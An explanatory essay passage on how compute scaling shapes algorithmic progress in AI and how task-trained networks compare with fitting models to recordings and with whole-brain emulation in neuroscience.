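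An invented example shows how one method can be worth different amounts at different scales. Suppose the error falls as C^(−0.05) with an old method and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is the amount of computing. To match the new method at C, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2:

| Computing used by the new method | Computing the old method needs to match it | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
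| 10^5 | 10^6 | 10-fold |
| 10^10 | 10^12 | 100-fold |

A researcher with a small machine might reasonably dismiss the new method as a minor improvement. Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue that limits on computing power would make such methods harder to discover and less useful. If they are right, algorithms in this field advance with hardware, although people still have to invent and test them.

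*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Developers may have concentrated on methods that suit large machines because they expected to have large machines. If hardware had stopped improving in 2012, they might have found methods that save more computing at small scales, but this can't be tested. Estimates based on published methods may also miss some of the best ones, because AI companies can keep innovations to themselves, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes.

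Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends on which older method one uses as the baseline, so no single figure can show how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from ideas. Computing power mattered a great deal by all the estimates, but they come from a field with abundant text to train on. Willeke and colleagues ran short of useful recordings long before they ran short of computing power, so models of brains may not improve in the same way.

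### Training compared with emulation

| | Fitting networks to recordings | Training networks on tasks | Emulating a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | varied recordings from living animals | text, images and problems with checkable answers | wiring, physiology and learning rules |
| Progress by late 2026 | good predictions for parts of the mouse's visual cortex | widely used systems that can do many hours of skilled work | no complete emulation, even of a worm |
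| What more computing power adds | little without more varied data | better performance and more efficient methods | larger and faster models, but no measurements |
| What it can teach about brains | how neurons respond, and sometimes what type they are | possible ways to perform a task | how the parts produce the behaviour, if the copy is accurate |

Training networks on tasks has produced far more useful results than simulating biological networks. Simulation could lag by a very long time if the neuroscientists who expect a human brain emulation around 2125 are right.

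The comparison is less one-sided for someone who wants to understand brains. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed model of the cortex that reproduces recorded activity but can't do anything useful. It contrasts this model with a speech and language network that predicts activity across the brain's language areas, although its design doesn't reflect biology. The paper proposes combining the two approaches by training networks on tasks while keeping the measured connections between brain regions and realistic rules for how activity changes. Lappalainen and colleagues did something similar at the level of cells in the fly's visual system, but they already knew what task that circuit performs.

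Wang and colleagues' model gives another reason to consider training as a way to study brains. They fitted it without anatomical data, yet the numbers that describe how each neuron responds also contained some information about its shape. A simple classifier used those numbers to predict which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to, and was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. This is far from enough to reconstruct a circuit, but it means fitted models can help researchers link what neurons do to their shape.

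Training on tasks cannot recover what a particular person remembers, because the tasks don't contain that information. Networks trained this way can still make emulation easier. They already trace neurons through microscope images, and *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that an AI system wrote a forecasting program that beat all earlier ZAPBench models except at predicting one step ahead. Such tools help researchers get more out of their recordings but can't replace them.
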